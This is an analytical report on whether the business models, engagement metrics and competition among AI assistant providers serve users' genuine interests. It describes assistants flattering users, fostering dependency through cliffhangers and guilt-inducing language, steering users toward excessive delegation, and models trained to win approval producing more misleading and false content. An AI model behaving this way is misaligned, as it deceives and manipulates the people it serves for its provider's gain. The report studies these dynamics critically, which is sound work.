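# Do commercial incentives push AI assistants toward their users' genuine interests?

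## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational products, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions, give advice and increasingly carry out tasks. Providers, the companies that build and sell these assistants, have to earn money from them, and people disagree about how this affects the product. Critics say a provider profits when people rely on its assistant more, whether or not it helps them. Defenders say competition, reputation and paying customers reward a provider for helping people, and that growing use is mostly what one should expect of a good tool.

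Suppose a woman runs a small catering business and has never learned to keep her own accounts. She asks an AI assistant whether she should learn to, or just photograph her receipts each month and let the assistant do the rest. Learning would take her six evenings, and keeping the accounts would then take two hours a month.

If the answer is to hand the work over, the provider gains a task that comes back every month. On a flat-fee plan, this gives her another reason to renew, though each batch of receipts uses some of the provider's computing. If she pays by use, the provider earns revenue from every batch. If she uses a free plan with advertising, every visit is another chance to show her an ad. If the answer is to learn, she uses the assistant for six evenings of tutoring and then probably needs it less. The provider may also gain her trust, her recommendation to other caterers and her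 return with a harder problem, but those are difficult to count.

Neither answer is right for everyone. A caterer who hates figures and has an accountant check things at year end may do well to delegate, while one with thin margins may need to see the numbers herself. But the provider's gain, at least in the short run, hardly depends on which kind of caterer it serves.

### Interests, preferences, engagement and reliance

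In this report, a user's genuine interests are what she would endorse on informed reflection, taking later effects into account, so the judgement is hers. If the caterer understood what she would lose by never learning and still preferred her evenings free, delegating would serve her interests. Some writers want a more demanding standard. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that free individual choice does not necessarily promote well-being, and concedes that an assistant built on that view has to offer guidance without becoming paternalistic. The less demanding standard used here avoids some of that difficulty, but it depends on a judgement that most people never make, so nobody can find that judgement in a usage log.

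Momentary preference is what pleases the user now. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, and companies measure it in time, messages or return visits. Momentary preference, engagement and genuine interest can each favor a different response. Late one evening the caterer pastes in an angry email to a supplier who has added a surcharge, and asks whether the email is fair. She wants to hear yes, send it and go to bed. But her contract allows the surcharge, and sending the email would lose her a supplier she needs, so a correction would serve her interest even though she would not welcome it. An assistant would get the most engagement by giving neither a quick yes nor a plain no, offering to go through the supplier's older messages with her, and asking her to come back tomorrow and say how it went.

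Researchers have begun to catalogue that last kind of behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, includes instructions for detecting tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. The tactics include cliffhangers, unresolved threads that give users a reason to return, and language that makes them feel guilty for being away.

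There is some evidence that heavy engagement can accompany lower well-being. A joint study by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes for users. The researchers stress that this correlation does not show causation, and lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. Either way, a provider cannot treat a long session as a sign that the customer was well served.

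Reliance is distinct from engagement. It means acting on an assistant's output without checking it, or handing it a task instead of doing it oneself. People who chat with an assistant for amusement can engage a great deal and rely on it very little, while people whose assistant files their accounts overnight can rely on it heavily with almost no engagement. Reliance is warranted when it leaves the user better off, given how dependable the assistant is and what she loses by not doing the task. Much of the public argument is about time spent in apps, but a fall in that time would not settle whether delegating tasks to assistants leaves users better off.

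### How providers earn money and shape their assistants

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. In November 2026, OpenAI told investors that it had about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Individuals who pay mostly do so by subscription. OpenAI has added advertising for free users and subscribers to its Go plan, and began testing it in the United States in February 2026. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* records the company's assurance that ads do not influence answers. Advertising is still a small part of the business. It brings in $3 billion a year, compared with about $50 billion for the whole company, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in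 Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That is roughly 6% if the two figures use the same basis.

Developers and businesses often pay by use (metered billing), usually per token, a fragment of text that the model processes. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, earns most of its money this way. In 2025, about $3.8 billion of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue came from customers paying by use and $789 million came from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending roughly $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which draws on the company's prospectus.

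Providers openly want use to grow. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, published in September, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), said that the company's business model lets it earn revenue as use grows. She reported that people on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Earlier that year, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) said that assistants were moving "from novelty to habit", which makes usage more predictable and strengthens the economics. Message counts alone cannot show whether people are finding new uses for the tool or using it compulsively, as a critic might infer from the word "habit". But the September figures also show people trying about twice as many distinct kinds of task, which looks more like finding new uses.

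Commercial incentives affect users only if they change what the assistant does, and that happens in training and testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure in some detail. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

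Before fully releasing a new version, OpenAI gives it to a small share of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns. User choices can also feed into training. OpenAI used preferences from millions of head-to-head comparisons for updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

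In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found that OpenAI began systematically tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. They also found that the rate at which people returned had become an important metric by April 2025.

Besides ratings and metrics, written principles can influence how an assistant behaves. Anthropic trains Claude partly on what it calls a constitution, a long description of the values and conduct it wants. The company says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but admits that outputs may not always live up to it. Such principles give a company a standard to weigh against ratings, but publishing them does not show that the company will put them first when the two conflict.

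### The worry

The critics argue that an assistant can come to encourage more delegation than its users would endorse, without anyone at the provider intending this or wishing users harm. Suppose two candidate versions differ slightly in how they answer the caterer's question, with the second more inclined to take the receipts than to teach the caterer what to do with them. Users of the second version return a little more often because they have left work with it. If the provider gives much weight to return visits, it releases that version and bases the next round of candidates on it. The excess delegation builds up over many such rounds.

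*ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that accompany a person over long periods, also predicts that a system optimised for engagement or retention may learn to increase dependence. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) adds that users would struggle to notice, since each response can look helpful on its own while the pattern across many of them serves the developer. It also treats the engagement metric as what developers optimise. By OpenAI's own account, however, user approval is one reward signal among several, and usage patterns are considered at the testing stage. Selection at that stage could still produce the drift that critics describe, but more slowly and with more chances for someone to object.

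Relying on an assistant can also erode the user's own skills. If the caterer hands over her accounts for two years, she gets no better at keeping them and may lose what ability she had to check them. Each month, delegating becomes the more sensible choice given the skills she has left, even if she would never have chosen the whole sequence. Some writers extend this argument to whole societies, which could gradually lose control of their affairs. Few of them want people to stop relying on assistants. *ComBodied Agents* says that prohibiting reliance is not the aim, and calls for systems that prompt people to build skills and that detect escalating over-reliance. So far, these arguments concern what the incentives would tend to produce, and do not show that any assistant now on sale behaves this way.

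### The opposing claim

OpenAI stated the contrary view on 4 August 2025, about three months after it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it told users, "Our goals are aligned with yours." OpenAI argued that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe long term. It said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows whether they find ChatGPT useful enough to come back.

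A company's description of its own aims is poor evidence of what it does, but OpenAI's statement is still useful because it describes a testable mechanism. OpenAI has given up screen time as its yardstick but kept return visits, which also measure engagement. The mechanism also depends on users relying on ChatGPT more, since a satisfied user wants it "to do more". OpenAI's example of success without screen time is an agent that books a doctor's appointment while the user is out of the app. This is consistent with the critics' prediction that people will delegate more. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether that is good for people.

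Defenders of the claim don't have to rely on OpenAI's word. A business can track repeat customers and still sell a good product, as many bakeries do. When customers can judge what they get and can go elsewhere, their return is good evidence that the product serves them, and a seller who wants more repeat business has to improve it. But casinos also have regulars, so repeat use doesn't always mean that customers benefit. For assistants, whether it does depends on four facts about the customer, the market and the firm.

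### The four conditions

For commercial incentives to push an assistant towards its users' genuine interests, all of the following have to hold:

1. Users can tell whether they are better off.
2. They can act on it, by leaving, paying less, using the assistant differently or complaining to effect.
3. The provider's profit responds to what they do.
4. The response reaches the model's behaviour.

These conditions form a chain, since each passes on what the one before it supplies. Suppose the caterer really would have been better off learning to do her own books, because her wedding menus lose money and she would have spotted this in the first month. The assistant advised her to send in the receipts instead, and she did.

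She may never find out, because the accounts that arrive each month are tidy, she is pleased with them, and nothing in them shows her the question she would have asked had she added up the columns herself. Economists call a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it a credence good, and advice is often one. The caterer is like a driver who asks a mechanic whether the car needs a repair that the mechanic would carry out. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) identifies a more severe harm, addiction to assistants that flatter and agree, and reports that users are often unable to recognise their own dependency. That finding is about one particular harm and may not apply to bookkeeping. But a customer who cannot see the loss will renew, and the provider will count her renewal as a success.

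Or she might find out but stay, because her records, categories and past corrections are all in one provider's system and moving them would take more effort than the harm seems worth. This is a switching cost, which is whatever a user loses in money, time or stored data by moving to a rival. If every rival gave the same advice, switching wouldn't help her either.

Even if she acts, the provider may lose no money. Suppose she learns to do her own bookkeeping and stops sending receipts, but keeps her flat-fee plan for menus and emails. The provider's revenue stays the same and its computing bill falls slightly. Under metered billing, the bad advice has earned the provider two years of extra fees, and when she stops sending receipts, its income from her only falls to what it would have been from the start with honest advice. The provider ends up worse off than if it had been honest only if she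 also takes other business away or warns her friends.

Finally, even if she cancels and the provider loses money, the advice may not change. The company sees a cancellation with no reason attached, and its training data may still contain the thumbs-up she gave in the first month, when the tidy accounts delighted her. A later version, trained in part on ratings like hers, gives the next caterer the same advice. OpenAI acknowledged a problem of this kind in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitting that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promising to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with regrets that surface in time, but not with a caterer who stays satisfied because she never learns what she missed.

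In practice each condition holds to a degree, and all four can often fail to hold together even if each one usually holds. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold together in only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). These numbers are invented and the conditions are surely not independent, but showing that one condition usually holds does not show much about whether all four hold together.

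A few attentive customers, reviewers and researchers can discipline a provider on behalf of all its users, provided that the assistant treats everyone alike. Memory and personalisation weaken that protection, because an assistant that adapts to each person could serve attentive users well and the rest badly. Outsiders can also make up for a particular condition that is not met. A business buyer may measure results that a private user cannot see, and a court that awards damages reduces the provider's profit even if the injured customer would never have left.

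If a condition fails, a provider may still treat its users well because its staff care about them or because it keeps to its written principles. But there is no longer a commercial reason to expect good treatment. Where revenue also rises with reliance, the provider still has an incentive to encourage delegation, and no commercial incentive to limit it.

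## Competition between providers

The simplest reason to expect a provider to treat its users well is that they can switch to a rival. If the caterer's assistant gives her poor advice and a rival's gives better, she moves and the provider loses her subscription. If enough customers do the same, poor advice reduces the provider's profit, whatever its intentions. But competition does not by itself help users recognise that they were badly served, and most of the difficulties below stem from this.

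### How much people compare and switch

ChatGPT's share of the assistant app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). Another analytics firm, which counts unique users across apps and the web, found that ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March 2026. But the market is still concentrated. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

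One in five AI users also uses more than one assistant, according to Apptopia data, again reported by Fortune. The overlap seems to be larger among people who pay. YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival* (2026) draws on the emailed receipts of 17,130 Americans with a paid Google AI plan. In the first half of 2026, 24.5% of them also paid for Claude and 19.3% for ChatGPT. The panel leans towards men and higher earners, and YipitData does not claim that it represents all of Google's subscribers.

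Some of these people use two assistants for the same job. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 70% of survey respondents used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60% used Gemini, so at least 30% used both. They are well placed to notice if one assistant teaches them and the other just does the work.

Users also leave assistants. Churn, the share of users who stop using an app, was 25% for ChatGPT and 36% for Claude, according to Apptopia data in EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. It is less clear why users choose one assistant over another. PYMNTS found that 73% of people on Android phones used Gemini, compared with 49% on iPhones, and attributed the gap mostly to Google's default placement. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* makes a similar argument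 about rivals that own search engines, operating systems and office software. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of assistant users, the leading products had similar satisfaction scores, and ChatGPT's users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for choosing it than better answers.

### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

The best-documented case of users switching assistants had little to do with ChatGPT or Claude as products. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States that Saturday, and the deal damaged ChatGPT's reputation with consumers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

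Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports Sensor Tower data showing that American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before, and that one-star reviews rose by 775%. These daily changes don't measure the share of users who left. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were down only 2% from the previous week. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, but from a low base, since ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger.

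The effect outlasted the weekend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at roughly 200% above their average, and that many of those users appeared to switch to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, but by a narrower margin than before. Claude's share of the American market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

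Survey evidence suggests a more modest change. Epoch AI, a research institute, and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults in three waves in March and April 2026 whether they had used Claude in the past week. In the first wave, 3.0% said yes, followed by 4.4% in the second and 4.3% in the third. The Pentagon affair also cannot explain all of ChatGPT's losses, because ChatGPT's share had already been falling for a year.

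The timing suggests that most of the people who switched early were reacting to OpenAI's conduct. One of them, a blogger who writes as Socrates, wrote in *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude* (2026) that he had moved "Not because of the technology" but because of the two companies' values. This is one person's account, and people who came later may well have come for the product.

The episode is encouraging for supporters of competition in one respect: a great many people left a dominant provider within days, and a rival made it easier for them. DesignRush's *Anthropic's Pentagon Contract Fallout* describes how Anthropic opened its memory import feature, previously limited to paying subscribers, to everyone on 2 March so that people leaving ChatGPT could bring their saved context with them. That reduces the difficulty of switching, which might have kept the caterer with her existing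 provider.

Anyone who read the news could form a view of a military contract, but it is much harder for users to work out whether ChatGPT's advice has left them better off over the past year. A provider that lost customers over such a contract learned that some contracts are unpopular, but nothing about whether its assistant takes on work that users would be better off doing themselves.

### A theorem about biased assistants

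A more ambitious argument for competition is that users can do well even if every assistant on the market is biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim.

In their model, a user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she does not know. Several providers offer assistants that have relevant information. Each provider cares which action she takes, and its preferences may differ from hers. The providers move first, and each fixes how its assistant will converse, much as a company does when it releases a trained model. They do so anticipating that the user will see how the assistants behave, consult them in the way that serves her best, and then act. The question is how well she does in a Nash equilibrium, where no provider could gain by changing its own assistant while the others stay as they are.

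The central assumption concerns the market as a whole. Write u(a, y) for the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for its value to provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the providers' preferences must come within a small error ε of the user's own, after adding or subtracting a constant, but no single provider's preferences have to be close to hers. In mathematical terms, her preferences must lie near the convex hull of theirs.

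Collina and colleagues illustrate this with assistants that advise doctors while favouring particular drug companies. In an example with invented numbers, Drug A is worth 6 to a patient and Drug B is worth 8, but she does not know which is better. The maker of Drug A sponsors one provider. That provider cares about her health, but it gains 3 if she takes A and loses 3 if she takes B, so it values the two outcomes at 9 and 5. Its rival is sponsored by the maker of Drug B and values them at 3 and 11. The two providers' values average 6 for Drug A and 8 for Drug B, the same as the patient's own.

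Suppose both assistants steer the patient to Drug A. The provider that favours Drug B gets 3, but could get 11 by having its assistant show her the evidence, so it will change its assistant. When she moves from A to B, that provider gains 8 and the other loses 4. The average of those changes is a gain of 2, which is also what the patient gains. When her values are an average of the providers' values, anything that makes her better off must also make at least one provider better off, and that provider has a reason to bring it about.

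The main theorem applies this reasoning to averages over all the cases an assistant will meet. If a single perfectly aligned assistant could lead the user to her best action, then in every Nash equilibrium she does at least as well as she would with that assistant, minus 2ε. This holds because in equilibrium no provider would gain by switching to the perfectly aligned assistant's behaviour, so the weighted average of the providers' gains from switching cannot be positive. That average is close to the user's own gain, so she could not gain much either. The bound is 2ε because the error ε enters once for the outcome before the switch and once for the outcome after it.

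Collina and colleagues also relax the assumptions about the user. In one version, she reports her honest beliefs to each assistant and usually picks the option that looks best. She still does nearly as well as possible, minus further losses from her mistakes and from what the conversation fails to convey. This result requires her knowledge and the assistants' to overlap enough that each can partly substitute for the other. In another version, she tries all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. The 2ε bound then holds without any assumption about how much a perfectly aligned assistant could teach her. This second version is closest to how a subscriber, or an employer choosing for its staff, might buy an assistant.

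The experiments mostly test whether a good weighted combination exists. In one, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfect providers. The best weighted combination of the rewordings had about 52% lower mean squared error than the best single rewording. In a similar test that used people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any single model did.

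Simple averaging did badly, and on films it did worse than the best single persona. If the personas had erred independently, averaging should have cancelled much of the error, so they probably shared some errors. That would not be surprising, since they were all the same model with different prompts.

The researchers also simulated the game in which the user picks one provider, with up to six providers and a handful of possible actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases going from one provider to two helped her significantly. These are small artificial markets, and Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized". In particular, their user, unlike the caterer, knows how each assistant behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her.

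### A bias that every provider shares

Unlike the two drug sponsors, who want opposite things, assistant providers may all want the same thing, since they all sell the use of an assistant and may all gain when customers hand over more work. Collina and colleagues do not discuss this case, so the analysis below extends their model, again with invented numbers.

In a variation of this example, the patient can also let the assistant manage her treatment and choose the drugs and doses itself. This is worth 7 to her, more than Drug A but less than Drug B. Both providers value it at 7 plus a bonus for the extra use.

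| | Patient | Provider favouring A | Provider favouring B | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Drug B | 8 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Delegate, bonus of 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delegate, bonus of 5 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With a bonus of 3, averaging does not help, because any average of 10 and 10 is 10. On average, the providers now prefer delegation to either drug. But the patient is still safe, because the provider that favours Drug B values it at 11 and so wants her to know that B is the better choice.

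The paper's condition gives the same answer, though with unequal weights. Collina and colleagues allow some weight on a dummy provider that is indifferent to everything the user does. If the provider favouring B gets a quarter of the weight and the dummy gets the rest, the weighted sum plus a constant is within 0.375 of the patient's own values. The theorem then guarantees her at least 8 − 0.75 = 7.25, which is more than the 7 she gets from delegating.

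With a bonus of 5, both providers prefer delegation to either drug. If both assistants recommend delegation, neither provider gains by telling her that Drug B is better, so both can keep recommending it. The best available weights now guarantee her only about 6.9, so the theorem no longer rules out delegation. The change comes when the bonus passes 4, because even the provider favouring Drug B would then rather she delegated.

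A shared bias defeats the argument only when it is stronger than the differences that give some provider a reason to speak up. Adding a provider with the same bias does not help the patient. Real providers earn money in different ways, but that seems to affect how much each gains from reliance rather than whether it gains.

### When customers cannot judge what they bought

The theorem assumes that the user understands what each assistant does for her. Economists have studied markets where customers lack that knowledge since at least 1973, when Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of credence goods, such as a mechanic's advice about a repair. Customers cannot easily judge the quality of these goods even after using them, whereas they can see the colour of a coat before buying it and learn the taste of a tinned soup by eating it. Darby and Karni argued that competition does not eliminate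 fraud in such markets, because checking is costly and an honest seller cannot easily prove its honesty.

An assistant's answers are often easy to check. A caterer who uses one will soon find out if a recipe fails or an invoice has the wrong total, but it is much harder for her to tell whether she should have learned to keep her own accounts. Competition could therefore make assistants more accurate while doing little to change how much work they encourage users to hand over.

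A company may not win customers by exposing a rival's tricks, as Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006. Suppose a hotel charges $80 for a room that costs $100 to provide, and makes up the difference with expensive extras that inattentive guests don't think about in advance. A rival charges the full $100 upfront and tells everyone about the trick. The guests who listen learn to avoid the extras, and then book the $80 room. The honest hotel has no reason to expose the trick, because it would be paying to educate customers for its competitor.

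Something similar could happen with assistants. Suppose a provider offers a cheap basic plan and makes its money from metered tasks that customers delegate later. A rival warns the caterer that she will end up delegating too much, so she keeps the cheap plan and does her own accounts. The argument is weaker under a flat fee, because extra delegation then brings in no extra revenue to subsidise a low price. It is also weaker if she finds it hard to resist the assistant's offers, because she then has to switch to the rival to protect herself.

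*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent model, in which switching itself can do harm. A dominant social media platform and a smaller rival each choose how much harmful content to show, meaning content that keeps people on the platform longer but leaves them worse off. The model's "rational" users take this harm into account when they choose a platform, and its "naive" users do not. The dominant platform has an advantage, possibly a tiny one, that makes it more attractive when both show the same content.

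Harmful content earns a platform more from each user but may drive rational users away. As long as the dominant platform wants to keep them, it has to limit harmful content, which also benefits its naive users without their knowing it. If the rational users all move to the rival, the dominant platform shows its remaining, naive users as much harmful content as it can. The rational users don't gain much either, because going back has become unattractive and the rival can worsen its own service until they are almost indifferent between using it and using nothing. Banchio and colleagues prove that, in any given market, users as a whole are better off in an equilibrium where everyone stays with the dominant platform than in any other equilibrium.

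Whether competition helps users overall depends on what share of them are rational. If few are, users do no better than they would under a monopoly. If the dominant platform has a large advantage, competition leaves users worse off than a monopoly would when the share is moderate, and better off when it is high.

This qualifies the earlier point that a few attentive customers can discipline a provider on behalf of everyone. They can do so only while the provider still hopes to keep them. A caterer who works out what she has lost and cancels helps herself, but the provider then has less reason to worry about the customers who have not noticed. The model fits some assistants better than others. The platforms in the model earn more the longer people stay, like a free assistant with advertising, whereas on a flat-fee plan long sessions cost the provider money.

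### Training a model to win

The arguments above are all theoretical. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models when they compete for approval. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the readers, each with a different personality.

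El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most readers preferred. In one variant, they also trained the models to predict the readers' comments. They had GPT-4o check new messages against the source material for false or harmful content. The table shows results for the variant with comments and omits two of the five kinds of problem they measured.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Messages with the problem, before and after |
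|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Across both training methods and all five kinds of problem, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The two exceptions were both in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell. In the one case that El and Zou checked with real people, participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

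The increases look larger as percentages than as the absolute rates in the table. Llama's misrepresentation rose by 14%, for example, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often, so dishonesty was not always what won readers over.

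El and Zou trained their models to win over an audience on behalf of a seller, a candidate or an influencer, whereas an assistant is supposed to work for the person it is talking to, so their study did not test competition between assistants. The simulated customers also saw only the pitches and never used the product, so the model faced no penalty for false claims. But a user who compares two answers side by side may be in much the same position if she cannot check them. The next section covers direct tests of how much real users reward flattery when they choose between answers.

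### What supporters reply

Supporters of competition can accept much of this but argue that people seldom judge complex products alone. Most car buyers cannot assess how a car would behave in a crash, but they can look up its safety rating. Similarly, the caterer might learn from reviews, benchmarks and expert users what she cannot find out for herself, and new companies might enter the market to serve people like her.

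Reviews work well for problems that users can see. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions around model releases, found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release in its data to get an adverse reception. One of the main complaints was about new weekly usage limits, which could cut people off in the middle of a task. Companies can easily notice complaints like that. Reviews are less useful for problems that users can't see. A caterer who is pleased with her tidy accounts may leave five stars even if they contain errors she hasn't noticed.

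Benchmarks are more promising because a tester can measure things that no single user would notice. The *EUDAIMONIA* evaluation, for example, could in principle let buyers compare assistants by their use of engagement tactics. This would help only if the results influenced what they buy, and the ChatGPT users in *Beyond Benchmarks* cared more about the interface than about better answers. A business with a procurement team might give the results more weight.

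Expert users help others mainly when they publish what they find, or when a provider changes its product to keep them. If they only leave, they may produce the split that Banchio and colleagues warn about. Enthusiasts may already choose differently from other users. *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll* (Harvey, 2026) reports that about twice as many readers of The Neuron, an AI newsletter, named Claude as their most-used tool as named ChatGPT. In a YouGov survey of American users of generative AI, 33.7% preferred ChatGPT in July 2026 and 18.2% preferred Gemini, the next most popular (EMARKETER, *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*). This is weak evidence of a split, because the newsletter's readers chose whether to vote and people who are keen on AI don't necessarily notice its harms.

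New entrants are probably the best reply. In the drug example with a bonus of 5, one more provider that did best when the patient took Drug B would break the arrangement. For the caterer, that provider might be a company that sells bookkeeping courses and offers an assistant designed to teach. Claude's growth shows that a small rival can expand quickly, though Claude had a well-funded company behind it and a news story that everyone could follow. The teaching company would have to convince customers of a loss they cannot see. Some of those it convinced would probably keep their old assistant and delegate less, which would be good for them but earn the company nothing.

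## What users prefer when they can choose

Competition gives providers a reason to supply what users choose, so it serves users' genuine interests only to the extent that they choose what is good for them. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its users, flatter them or supply arguments for what they already think. People enjoy agreement, but they often ask for advice because they suspect they may be wrong. If they prefer an assistant that agrees with them even when its agreement harms them, a provider that follows their choices will harm them.

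### Advice on economic decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for supporters of competition. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited about 1,500 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that economists often study. In one task, participants divided money between a savings account and a share fund. In another they estimated a tax bill, and in a third they received $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger.

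Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a little or a lot. In the control condition, they went straight to the decision. In the other two conditions, they talked for a few minutes before deciding to a chatbot that ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The baseline chatbot had instructions meant to imitate products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and in their reasons for it. Everyone did three or four tasks in each condition.

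Even the baseline chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed the considerations for and against each option and had another language model record which ones came up. On average, 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

The experiment mainly tested whether such advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In the control condition, participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices on a task vary). After talking to the baseline chatbot, those leaning towards a higher number chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would have, and those leaning towards a lower number chose 0.10 higher. The gap between the groups shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth, with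 similar reductions in moral and non-moral tasks and in simple and complex ones. Of 249 researchers who answered a survey about the experiment, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive the two groups further apart.

More moderate choices are not necessarily better ones, but some tasks had correct answers. On those, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a conversation with the baseline chatbot than without one, probably because even a sycophantic chatbot mentions things the user has overlooked. For example, one participant was inclined to sign up for many paid counting jobs. The chatbot replied that more jobs would bring in more money, but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect.

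With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap barely narrowed, so sycophancy did influence people. But even this chatbot did not push them further apart than they would have been without a conversation.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. Conlon and Schwardmann acted on one of these choices for 1% of participants, so everyone had some reason to answer truthfully.

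| | More sycophantic, compared with baseline | GPT-5.2, compared with GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 | 3.52 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 | 3.51 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points | 65% |

The drop of 1.5 percentage points could be due to chance, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. But its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 3 points to roughly no change, which makes it unlikely that people wanted more sycophancy. The choice of underlying model made over three times as much difference. A provider that wanted these users to come back would have done better to improve its model than to make it more agreeable.

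Participants also gave higher ratings to the baseline chatbot, which seems to have served them better than the more sycophantic version. The sycophantic version made them more confident in their answers but reduced their errors by less, though the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. A provider that chose between the two based on users' confidence would therefore have picked the more sycophantic one.

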